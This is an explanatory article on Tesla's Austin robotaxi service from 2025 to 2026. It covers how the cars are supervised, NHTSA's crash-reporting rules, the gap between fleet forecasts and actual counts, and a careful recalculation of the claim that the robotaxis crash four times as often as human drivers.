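# Tesla's driverless robotaxis in Austin and the March 2026 report that only four were left

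## What Tesla's robotaxi service is and what "unsupervised" means

In March 2026, the car website Jalopnik reported that Tesla seemed to have only four robotaxis left in Austin, Texas, that ran without a Tesla employee on board, down from eight (*Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*). Jalopnik also repeated a claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers.

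A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software drives. Tesla, the electric-car maker led by Elon Musk, opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025. By November 2026 it had extended the service to seven more cities in Texas and Florida, and it ran a separate one in the San Francisco Bay Area with a driver at the wheel. The March 2026 count of four came from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts the cars using sightings sent in by the public. The site listed 37 Tesla robotaxis in Austin at the time, so on its figures most of the fleet still had an employee inside. The four belonged to a small group that Tesla calls "unsupervised". Tesla uses that word to describe who is in the car, and other people may still be watching from outside.

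### The ride and the car

Passengers order a robotaxi through an app, much as they would an Uber. According to Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, the rider enters a destination, which must be inside the service area on the app's map, and sees an estimated fare and waiting time. When the car arrives, the rider checks its license plate against the app, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps "Start". During the trip, the rider can call support or ask the car to pull over. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* gives nearly the same steps for the Cybercab, the two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals that joined the service in September 2026.

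At launch, the service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, excluded airports and charged a flat fare of $4.20, according to Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. Tesla has since enlarged the service area and begun running around the clock, but the robotaxis still drive only inside a boundary that Tesla sets.

The Austin robotaxis of early 2026 were Model Ys, the small SUV that Tesla sells to the public. They ran a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software that Tesla also sells to owners, who must supervise it. The car has eight cameras but no lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, uses lidar. Tesla's software therefore has to estimate distances from images, while a Waymo car can also measure them. The car website ArenaEV suggested that the lack of lidar also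 makes the work of Tesla's remote staff harder, since they see the road through the same cameras. That is plausible, but knowing which sensors a car has isn't enough to judge how safely it drives.

### Who is watching the car

Tesla has used four arrangements for keeping a person in the loop.

In the most cautious arrangement, which Tesla uses in the Bay Area, a safety driver sits in the driver's seat and uses FSD (Supervised), the version that owners buy. Tesla's App Store text, which Appfelstrudel copied in *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026), called those rides "non-autonomous". If the software makes a mistake, the driver can steer or brake as in any other car.

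In Austin, Tesla began instead with a safety monitor, an employee who sat in the front passenger seat, according to InsideEVs. A monitor can stop the car from there but has no steering wheel or pedals to drive it.

On January 22, 2026, Musk announced rides in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, added that only "a few" cars would run this way at first and that their share would grow, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The same day, Electrek's *Tesla didn't remove the Robotaxi safety monitor* (2026) cited a video of two such robotaxis, each closely followed by a black Tesla, and concluded that Tesla had merely moved the monitor into another vehicle. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) read Musk's announcement as literally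 true, since he had said only that there was no monitor "in the car".

The two readings are compatible, and the video partly supports both. It is good evidence that Tesla had cars following at least some of the early rides. However, someone in a following car sees less of the road ahead than a monitor in the front seat, and footage from the street cannot show whether that person could stop the robotaxi. A few clips from January also cannot establish how long the practice lasted. In March, Jalopnik wrote only that the unsupervised cars "might" still be followed.

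The last role is the remote operator, who helps the car over a data link. Tesla described this job in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had questioned seven companies in February 2026. Markey's office published the replies in one file, which begins with the trucking company Aurora's reply, Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026), and includes Tesla's letter of March 26. Tesla wrote that its operators step in only when the software or a rider requests help. They can talk to the rider, suggest or change the car's path, nudge it a short way forward or back, give it a new destination, or reboot the system. If all of that fails, an operator may drive the car directly, but can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

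These limits restrict how far a remote operator can replace a safety monitor. A safety monitor watches for mistakes that the software has not detected, such as a drift into the wrong lane. By Tesla's account, a remote operator answers a queue of requests and does not connect to cars at will, so the help reaches only cars whose software has already detected that they are stuck. An operator who cannot take control above 2 mph also cannot prevent a collision at 30 mph. Remote operation also has its own risks. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that Tesla had filed four new crash reports, one of them for a collision formally classed as "remote operator".

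Waymo also employs remote staff, but wrote to Markey that they do not drive. They answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice. However, Waymo has a tool that lets a trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. Axios, in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), reported that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Outsiders can't calculate the same ratio for Tesla, because its letter names two remote centers, in Austin and Palo Alto, but doesn't give the number of operators at either.

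None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found Tesla's refusal the most troubling because Tesla's remote staff are allowed to drive the cars. Tesla said it left some questions unanswered because the answers would reveal trade secrets.

Tesla calls a robotaxi unsupervised when it has neither a driver at the wheel nor a safety monitor in the passenger seat. A chase car may still follow it, and remote operators remain on call, but no employee on board can stop the car, which is a considerable change for passengers. Tesla took months to extend unsupervised driving beyond a handful of vehicles. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, did not judge until August 2026 that the Austin fleet as a whole seemed to be running this way.

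### Level 2, Level 4 and the duty to report crashes

Where the human is also affects the crash figures, because American regulators ask for different reports on different kinds of system. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, uses those grades in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

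A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time in some circumstances, but the human driver must stay fully engaged at all times. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of one city, and needs no human ready to take over. Anyone on board counts as a passenger. NHTSA calls Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems", or ADS, and asks for more crash reports on them than on Level 2 systems.

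In the Bay Area, the employee at the wheel is the driver and the software assists, which makes it Level 2 by Tesla's own description. An Austin robotaxi with a monitor in the passenger seat has nobody in position to do the driver's job, so the software must be doing it. Tesla accepts this, calling the software an automated driving system (ADS) in its letter to Markey and filing its robotaxi crashes as ADS reports.

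NHTSA defines an ADS by what the system can do "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", and includes prototypes that a company intends to develop to that level. A company testing a Level 4 prototype must therefore file ADS reports even with a driver at the wheel. A company that carries passengers through traffic with the driver's seat empty can hardly claim that its software only assists a driver. Tesla thus had to file ADS reports for Austin from the first day, and removing the monitors in January 2026 did not change what it had to file.

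The duty to report comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, six days before Tesla's launch. After reading fourteen public comments, NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged, as it explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It also said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

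The order covers a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company's obligations then depend on the outcome. The first row in the table that fits the crash applies.

| Outcome of the crash | ADS (Austin robotaxis) | Level 2 (driver at the wheel) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
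| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

If a robotaxi in Austin scrapes a pole and does $200 of damage, Tesla must report it. In the Bay Area, where the cars have a driver at the wheel, Tesla need not report even a $5,000 collision unless an air bag opens, someone goes to the hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The public crash record is therefore much fuller for Austin than for the Bay Area, and comparing raw crash counts would make the cars with drivers look safer than they are.

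The $1,000 threshold is new in the 2025 version. NHTSA added it to filter out many reports of another vehicle bumping a stationary car, reasoning that they seldom help it find defects. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, objected that the new order dropped reports that companies once had to make and did little about underreporting. The gap is probably modest for Tesla's robotaxis, because the order still covers every crash in which the robotaxi hits something and causes damage, however slight, and those crashes bear most directly on its driving.

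Each report gives the make and model of the car, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and how badly anyone was hurt. It also includes a written narrative of what happened before, during and after the crash. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. The company has to mark the exact passages it wants withheld from the narrative and send a separate request with its reasons. NHTSA then withholds the marked text until its chief counsel rules on the request.

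Without the narrative, an outside reader can learn from the remaining fields that a robotaxi and another car collided at low speed, but often not who was at fault. Tesla used the provision heavily at first. In February 2026, DSHR's Blog (2026) carried a complaint that every other company in the database published full narratives while Tesla withheld its own.

The reports also omit how many vehicles a company operates and how far they travel, which anyone judging the service would want to know. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to provide either number. NHTSA treats the order as an early warning of defects, and in May 2026 it declined to add mileage because it had not designed the program to compare companies. Anyone who wanted to know the size of Tesla's unsupervised fleet in March 2026 had to count cars in the street, and the critics who calculated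 a crash rate that February had to estimate the miles from Tesla's earnings reports.

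## June 2025 to early March 2026: from a monitor in every car to a few cars without one

In 2019, Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road by 2020 (Mathews, 2025, *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day*). Tesla had none by then. According to Condon (2025), in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, Musk promised them for the following year and missed that date too.

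On January 29, 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would begin offering paid rides in Austin in June. Analysts and people in the industry had not thought it realistic to start that early, according to Mathews (2025) in *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*. Electrek later pointed out that Musk had also promised that only passengers would be in the cars. Tesla did start the service in June, but with an employee in every car.

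Texas law made a quick start easier because it gives the city of Austin no authority to enforce rules on self-driving cars. City staff could ask Tesla for information but could not require it. In late May, Mathews found that the fire and transportation departments were still waiting for the guides that tell emergency crews how to handle a robotaxi. The transportation department did not know what level of automation Tesla was testing, and NHTSA had asked Tesla the same thing in a letter that month. Andre Jordan, a division chief at the fire department, was more at ease. Tesla had driven a robotaxi alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street for city staff, and had added four safeguards to its launch plans, which Jordan found reassuring but declined to describe.

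### The launch and the first videos

Tesla opened the service on June 22, 2025. Condon puts the initial fleet at 10 or 12 cars, while Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025) puts it at 10 to 20. Most of the first passengers were investors, analysts and social media personalities whom Tesla had invited. They paid a flat $4.20 fare and rode with a safety monitor, while other staff watched remotely. The cars avoided difficult intersections and bad weather, and Musk had said in May that they would serve "only the parts that are the safest", as Reuters' *Tesla on track to launch robotaxi trial in Austin, Texas* (2025) reported.

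The invited riders, mostly fans, posted videos showing hours of uneventful driving, but also some mistakes. Rob Maurer, a Tesla investor, filmed his car entering an intersection in a left-turn lane, hesitating, and then driving straight on into a lane for oncoming traffic. The lane was empty, and the car stayed in it for about six seconds before crossing a double yellow line to get back, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Videos Show Speeding, Driving into Wrong Lane* (2025). Other clips showed robotaxis speeding, driving over a curb and letting passengers out in the middle of a multi-lane road. In one, the monitor pressed a button to stop the car because a delivery truck ahead had started backing up.

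Ed Niedermeyer, who has written a book about Tesla, filmed a robotaxi from another vehicle as it braked hard twice while passing parked police cars. The first "safety concern" that the city of Austin listed for Tesla's service on its public dashboard was an incident matching that description, according to Fox Business' *Tesla's newly launched robotaxi service experiences driving issues, traffic problems* (2025).

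Reuters confirmed the locations of at least 11 videos that showed problems, though none showed a crash. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that it was "awfully early" to have so many videos of erratic driving. Alain Kornhauser, a professor of operations research at Princeton, thought the cars had handled the situations "very well and likely better than even good drivers". He argued that driving slower than the surrounding traffic would be more dangerous.

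Kornhauser's argument is a fair defense of modest speeding, but not of driving in the oncoming lane or letting a passenger out into a six-lane road. Kara Kockelman, a transportation engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, called such drop-offs "pretty dangerous". The mileage also supports Koopman's view. Tesla's chief financial officer said on July 23 that the service had driven 7,000 miles, according to Fortune (2025). If the cars drove about as much in the first days as they did later, the videos that Reuters examined came from roughly a thousand miles of driving, about what an average American motorist covers in a month. Most motorists do not make eleven mistakes worth filming in that time, although the clips vary a lot in seriousness and few motorists have passengers filming every trip.

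Tesla's rivals had similar trouble when they started. Over the previous two years, Austin officials had logged dozens of cases in which robotaxis from Waymo and from Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked traffic, failed to follow police directions, or responded incorrectly to emergency vehicles and road closures.

NHTSA contacted Tesla on June 23, the day after the launch. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted the agency as saying it was "in contact with the manufacturer to gather additional information". NHTSA also said that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance, but sets safety standards and follows up when it learns of a possible defect. Jalopnik later wrote that NHTSA had "opened an investigation" into the first-day driving, but Jason Turchin, a product liability lawyer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez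 that contacting a company is not the same as opening an investigation. NHTSA did have a formal investigation open at the time into crashes of customers' cars running FSD (Supervised).

### Large targets, small fleet

In a CNBC interview on May 20, 2025, Musk said that Tesla would start with about 10 cars for a week, then go to "20, 30, 40", and would "probably be at 1,000 within a few months", as quoted by InsideEVs.

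Three weeks after the launch, the fleet still had about 10 cars. On July 14, Tesla enlarged the service area and raised the fare to $6.90. The same day, a robotaxi carrying Joe Tegtmeyer, an enthusiast who films Tesla's projects, failed to detect a train approaching a railroad crossing, and the monitor had to stop the car. Tegtmeyer described the incident as something to "be polished up" and asked for more cars, because waits had reached 20 minutes.

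*'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported the opposite view from Elias Martinez, who runs the FSD Community Tracker, a database where Tesla owners upload the problems they have with FSD. For the version owners could then use, the database recorded one critical disengagement, a serious case in which the driver had to take over, about every 340 miles. Martinez thought the robotaxis drove much like that version, since they made the same sorts of mistakes.

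He argued that dangerous moments increase with miles driven, so a fleet can only grow safely if the software improves or a person in each car catches the errors. At one critical disengagement per 340 miles, the 7,000 miles that Tesla reported in July would have included about 20, and a thousand cars driving 100 miles a day each would have nearly 300 every day. The robotaxis' rate may have been much lower, because they ran newer software in an area that Tesla had picked for being easy. Tesla did not publish a figure that would show whether it was, and Martinez objected to that secrecy as much as to the driving.

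On the July 23 earnings call, Musk said Tesla would "probably" offer autonomous rides to "half the population of the U.S." by the end of the year, provided that regulators approved and Tesla first proved the cars safe. InsideEVs later added up the populations of the cities where Tesla operated or had said it would expand, and got about 15 million people, or 4.5% of the country.

On September 1, Tesla began taking passengers on highways and moved the monitor into the driver's seat for those trips, according to Electrek. Having the wheel and pedals within reach matters more at highway speed, where stopping in a lane can cause a crash. But in a post that month, quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk says Tesla will take Safety Drivers out of Robotaxi*, Musk wrote that the monitors were there "for the first few months to be extra safe" and should be gone by the end of the year.

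By then Tesla was driving far more than in the first weeks. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) puts the Austin total at a quarter of a million miles by October. Its summary calls those miles "unsupervised", although every car carrying passengers still had a monitor on board. Tesla used the word in a different sense in 2026.

Musk's next target for Austin was 500 robotaxis by the end of 2025, a prediction he made in an episode of the All-In podcast released on October 31, according to Electrek (2025). With his figure for the Bay Area, that made 1,500, the total used in IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*. On November 25, Musk replied to users' complaints that they could hardly get a car by saying that the Austin fleet "should roughly double next month", as Reuters' *Tesla CEO Musk says Austin robotaxi fleet to double next month* (2025) reported. Doubling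 the fleet would bring it to 500 only if Tesla already had about 250 cars in Austin.

Tesla had far fewer than that. In December, Ethan McKanna, a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University who logged the cars using data from Tesla's app, had found 34 in Austin, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Is Only 34 Cars* (2025). He had found another 128 in the Bay Area. The Austin figure was about 7% of Musk's October target and 3% of his May target. An outside count can miss cars, but McKanna's would have had to miss more than nine out of ten for the fleet to total 500.

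It is less clear how many of the 34 were working at any one time. McKanna guessed one to five, but called this speculative. He relied on someone who had watched the depot, on erratic waiting times and on getting the same car repeatedly when he used the service. Tesla's mileage suggests that his guess was too low, at least for the autumn. Between the July and October earnings calls, the Austin total grew by about 243,000 miles, or about 2,700 a day. Five cars would have had to average 30 mph for 18 hours a day to cover that distance. Either more cars were out, or Tesla's total included a lot of driving without passengers. Passengers noticed a shortage in any case. When the editor of InsideEVs visited Austin in December, he often had to wait 15 to 25 minutes for a car downtown.

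### Taking the monitors out

On December 14, 2025, someone filmed a Model Y driving through Austin with apparently nobody inside. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025) reported that Musk had confirmed Tesla was testing without occupants. Landymore's *We’re Bracing for an Accident* described at least two such cars in the footage circulating that weekend. The same month, Musk told a hackathon at his AI company xAI that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved" and that driverless rides would start in about three weeks.

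At the end of December, every robotaxi carrying the public still had an employee inside. Tesla had tried the cars empty and with its own staff on board, which Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* described as only technically fulfilling Musk's year-end promise. Public rides without a monitor began on January 22, 2026, about three weeks after the deadline, a much smaller miss than on the fleet targets.

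Musk announced the change by sharing a video from a former Tesla engineer who had taken a ride without a monitor. Elluswamy was more precise about the scale, writing that only "a few" unmonitored cars would run among the monitored ones at first. Tesla's shares rose as much as 4% that day, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026), while Uber's and Lyft's fell more than 3% before partly recovering.

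The Drive guessed that a recent change in FSD had given Tesla the confidence to remove the monitors. Earlier versions handed control to the driver immediately after certain errors, but the newer software keeps trying to recover while it waits for the driver to take over. That is useful in a car with nobody at the wheel, though The Drive was describing the software that owners use.

The videos of chase cars appeared within a day. One of them, which The Drive used as its main evidence, came from Tegtmeyer, the enthusiast whose robotaxi had failed to detect the train in July. He had no obvious reason to make Tesla look bad, so his footage is more convincing than a critic's would have been. Neither Musk nor Elluswamy mentioned the chase cars in his announcement. The Drive expected Tesla to keep using them as long as FSD sometimes needs a human to step in.

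When a chase car follows a robotaxi, Tesla has to pay for a second vehicle and at least one employee to earn a single fare, so removing the monitor this way saves no money. It makes sense as a step in testing, when a company wants to learn how the car behaves with nobody inside but still wants staff close by. It may also be one reason the group stayed small, since each extra robotaxi supervised this way would need its own chase car.

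### Looking for a car without a monitor

For the first week, passengers who wanted an unsupervised ride had great trouble finding one. David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast known for driving 10,000 miles on FSD without having to intervene, traveled to Austin to look for one. All 42 of his rides had a monitor, who sat in the driver's seat on the last five. On each trip, he also saw four or five Teslas that seemed to be mapping the area instead of serving passengers.

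Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) took Moss's experience as evidence of a marketing stunt. It noted that Musk had made his announcement six days before Tesla reported its quarterly results. It also pointed to June 2025, when a Model Y drove itself 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home. Tesla celebrated the delivery but, by Electrek's account, never repeated it.

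Moss's result shows that unsupervised rides were rare, as Tesla had already said, but it doesn't rule out that a couple of cars were giving them. If one ride in ten had been unsupervised and each ride had been an independent draw, he would have had only about a 1% chance of missing them all. At one in twenty, the chance rises to about 12%. One in twenty is roughly two cars in a fleet of some 35, and Elluswamy had promised only "a few". The evidence is weaker still because the app can send a rider the same car repeatedly, so the draws were not really independent.

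An ice storm hit Austin from January 24, and Tesla suspended the service for two days. Electrek treated the storm as a convenient excuse, since it made Tesla's claim harder to check. But a company that had just taken its employees out of a few cars would have good reason to be slow about sending those cars back out after ice. Electrek's stronger point was that the service had resumed by January 28 and riders were still not reporting unsupervised trips. It wrongly predicted that Tesla would never repeat the rides; observers recorded several more cars without monitors before the March report.

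### Caution or delay

Before Tesla removed any monitors, Musk explained on the October earnings call why the company was going slowly. He said it was trying to be "actually paranoid about deployment", because "even one accident will be front-page headline news worldwide", according to the Star-Telegram (2026). Cruise had shown the risk when its service shut down in 2024, the year after one of its robotaxis was involved in a serious accident with a pedestrian.

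Starting with a few cars also limits the harm that an undiscovered fault can do. Even Electrek, which was scathing about the January announcement, credited Elluswamy with a gradual approach and compared it to how Waymo removed its own safety drivers. It then asked why Tesla needed to be gradual if unsupervised driving was, in Musk's phrase, "pretty much solved". That is a good objection to the phrase but not to the policy, since a careful company would start small even with software it trusted.

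Two Wall Street analysts doubted the schedule at the launch. Seth Goldstein of Morningstar told Condon that Musk was promising too much, too quickly, and that testing would "take a while". Garrett Nelson of CFRA questioned how fast Tesla could expand from a dozen cars. By January 2026, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO described Tesla as falling further behind. Waymo had given 14 million paid rides without an employee on board in 2025, and Tesla had not yet given one. Waymo had started driverless rides around Phoenix in late 2018.

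Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush, who had called the first rides "the future", told investors in January to expect Tesla robotaxis in 30 cities during 2026. By November, Tesla had reached eight cities, not counting the Bay Area.

Tesla removed the monitors from a few cars after seven months of public service, which is a reasonable pace for a new robotaxi company. The pace seems slow mainly in comparison with Musk's forecasts, which left almost no time for the testing he described in October as essential. Investors had more reason to complain about the delays than passengers did, because the delays kept an employee in the car.

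The whole fleet also grew slowly that winter. In February, Electrek put it at about 42 cars in Austin. Waymo had more than 100 cars there running without an employee on board, and provided about a fifth of all Uber rides in the city. Tesla's crashes were another reason for it to hold back. By the time Tesla removed the first monitors, it had reported to NHTSA nine crashes in Austin during 2025, all while its public rides still had an employee on board.

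## February 2026: how "four times the human crash rate" was calculated

In its March article about the shrinking unsupervised fleet, Jalopnik mentioned that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers. The claim comes from its February article, *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*, which took its numbers from Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026). Electrek divided an estimated 800,000 miles of robotaxi driving by the 14 crashes Tesla had reported to NHTSA, and got one crash every 57,000 miles. It compared that with Tesla's own figure for the average American driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

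The crash and mileage data both end in mid-January 2026, about a week before Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor. The four-times figure therefore describes robotaxis with an employee on board. Jalopnik put it next to a count of robotaxis without one, and a reader could easily assume that both figures described the same robotaxis.

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covered the 14 crashes on the same day as Electrek but did not calculate a crash rate. Gizmodo's *Tesla Robotaxis Reportedly Crashing at a Rate That’s 4x Higher Than Humans* and two Fortune articles, among others, soon repeated Electrek's rate. None of them estimated the miles independently, so they add no evidence for the rate.

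### The 14 crashes

Tesla had reported nine crashes for July through November 2025. NHTSA's February release added five more. In December, a robotaxi driving straight ahead at 17 mph hit a fixed object. In January, one collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph, one was stopped when it and an Austin city bus collided, and two backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph. Both backing crashes happened in parking lots, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Reports 14 Robotaxi Crashes in Texas Pilot*, a reprint of Bloomberg's article. Nobody was hurt in the five crashes, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

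Tesla had also revised an older report. In July 2025, a robotaxi turning right at 2 mph had collided with an SUV, and Tesla first reported only property damage. In December it submitted a third version, which recorded a minor injury with hospital treatment. Electrek called this a delayed admission. The public record doesn't show when Tesla learned of the hospital visit, so it's unclear whether Tesla delayed reporting it.

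Sorted by how fast the robotaxi was moving, the 14 crashes in Electrek's list look like this:

| Robotaxi's speed | Crashes | What it collided with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 4 | SUV, cyclist, bus, "other" |
| 1 to 2 mph | 3 | SUV, fixed object, pole or tree |
| 4 to 8 mph | 4 | Heavy truck, passenger car, two fixed objects |
| 17 to 27 mph | 3 | Fixed object, "other", animal |

Half of the crashes happened with the robotaxi at 2 mph or less. These crashes can still be serious, since a stationary car can take a hard hit, and the crash that put someone in the hospital happened at 2 mph. Some entries are also odd, such as the one that lists a robotaxi as "stopped" when it hit an animal at 27 mph. Outsiders could not check these entries until May, when the narratives Tesla had withheld became public.

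### Estimating the miles

Tesla does not publish a running mileage for Austin, so Electrek worked from a chart titled "Cumulative Paid Robotaxi Miles" in Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2025 Update* (2026), which Tesla gave shareholders in late January. Electrek read the curve as roughly 700,000 miles through November and added about 100,000 for the weeks to mid-January.

A few weeks earlier, in January, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* had read the same chart as showing about 500,000 miles in November. In July, Electrek's *Tesla says ‘Robotaxi’ is expanding* (2026) used the chart to estimate about 150,000 paid miles for the third quarter of 2025 and 450,000 for the fourth, or 600,000 by New Year. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) also put the total at just over 600,000 when the update came out. The figure of 700,000 by November was therefore probably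 too high. The mistake may have arisen because 700,000 is the top of the chart's vertical axis.

The error has a limited effect because the extrapolation was short. Starting from 600,000 miles at New Year, the total would have reached between 670,000 and 750,000 by mid-January, depending on whether Tesla kept its fourth-quarter pace or had already moved to its faster early-2026 pace. If the total was 700,000 miles, the robotaxis had one crash every 50,000 miles, which raises the ratio of their crash rate to Tesla's figure for human drivers from 4.0 to 4.6.

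The November mileage figure matters more for the trend. Electrek wrote that the crash rate "keeps getting worse", and Jalopnik agreed, because 36% of the crashes came from the last two months. If the fleet had driven 700,000 miles by the end of November and 800,000 by mid-January, the rate rose from one crash per 78,000 miles through November to one per 20,000 afterwards, which would be alarming. With the January reading of 500,000 miles by the end of November, the rate went from one per 56,000 to one per 60,000, which is almost no change, and the last six weeks had 36% of the crashes and 38% of the miles. Electrek's cumulative rates were also steady, since it had reported one crash per 62,500 miles in October 2025.

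A more serious problem is that the chart, according to its title, counts only paid miles. Robotaxis also drive without passengers, on the way to a pickup or back to the depot, and Tesla has to report any crashes on those trips. Electrek's calculation therefore includes crashes from all the driving but miles from only part of it, which makes the robotaxis look worse than they are. Tesla has not said how many unpaid miles they drive. If they drove one for every two paid miles, 800,000 paid miles would mean 1.2 million in all, and the ratio would drop to 2.7.

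However, the chart may include Bay Area rides, because Tesla also uses the name Robotaxi for its service there. The table of cities beside the chart includes the Bay Area, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists it as one of seven areas where Robotaxi is "live". If the chart does include those rides, Electrek divided the Austin crashes by the miles of both services, which would lower the calculated crash rate.

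The mileage figure probably includes the Bay Area. By Electrek's reading, the service added about 900,000 paid miles in the first quarter of 2026, or 10,000 a day. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) supports this, reporting that paid miles nearly doubled from the previous quarter. Austin had about 42 robotaxis at the time, so each would have had to drive about 240 paid miles a day. That is hard to believe of a service that Electrek found available less than 20% of the time. With the Bay Area included, Tesla had about 500 cars, according to Musk, and each would have needed to average only about 20 paid miles a day.

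Tesla has given only one total for Austin alone, the quarter of a million miles it announced in late October. The total was 7,000 on July 23, so the cars covered about 2,700 miles a day over the three months in between. Another 85 days at that pace would have brought them to about 480,000 miles by mid-January, and Tesla's crash rate would be 6.7 times the human rate. To reach 800,000, they would have had to drive about 6,500 miles a day, 2.4 times as far as before. Tesla was adding cars, so the true figure may well lie between the two. The estimate of 800,000 therefore seems more likely to understate Tesla's crash rate than to overstate it, though nobody outside the company can be sure.

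### The sum and its margin of error

If the robotaxis drove 800,000 miles, their 14 crashes work out to one per 57,000 miles. Dividing the human figure of 229,000 miles per crash by 57,000 gives 4.0. Jalopnik wrote "exactly 4.018 times", but the extra digits come from rounding 57,143 down to 57,000, and the mileage is uncertain by far more than that rounding.

Electrek used two other figures for human drivers in its January and February articles. One is a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, which it attributed to NHTSA. The other is an estimate of one crash every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* lists all three figures, and the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers differs considerably depending on which is used.

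| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Ratio for 14 crashes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 to 14.7 |
| Tesla's "minor collision" | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 to 6.7 |
| Estimate with unreported crashes | 200,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 to 5.9 |

The last column shows how much chance could have affected the result. Fourteen crashes is a small count, so an equally safe fleet might have had ten or eighteen over the same distance. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is then about 7.7 to 23.5 crashes. Dividing those limits by the 3.5 crashes expected of human drivers gives a ratio between 2.2 and 6.7.

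So the true multiple could easily be three or six, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the fleet's true rate were one crash every 229,000 miles, the chance of 14 or more crashes in 800,000 miles would be about 1 in 55,000. An error in the mileage would also have to be enormous to explain the gap. For 14 crashes to match Tesla's figure for human drivers, the Austin cars would have had to drive 3.2 million miles. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reports that the whole service, including the Bay Area, had recorded only about 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June 2026.

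According to Government Technology, NHTSA's next release covered incidents through February 17 and added one Tesla crash, a collision with a fixed object in a construction or utility work area. If that quarter's 900,000 paid miles were spread evenly, the new total of 15 crashes by mid-February would lower the estimate slightly, to one crash per 72,000 miles, or 3.2 times the human rate. Some February crashes may have been missing, because Tesla had until mid-March to report the less serious ones.

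However, the Poisson range accounts only for chance, not for the fact that the robotaxi and human figures count different kinds of events.

### What counts as a crash

Under the Standing General Order, Tesla can skip reporting damage below $1,000 only when another vehicle hits the robotaxi. If the robotaxi scrapes a pole at 1 mph, Tesla must report it. Few human drivers would report that to anyone, so the ratio of 8.8 is the least useful of the three, because it compares nearly all of the robotaxis' crashes with only the human crashes that were reported to the police.

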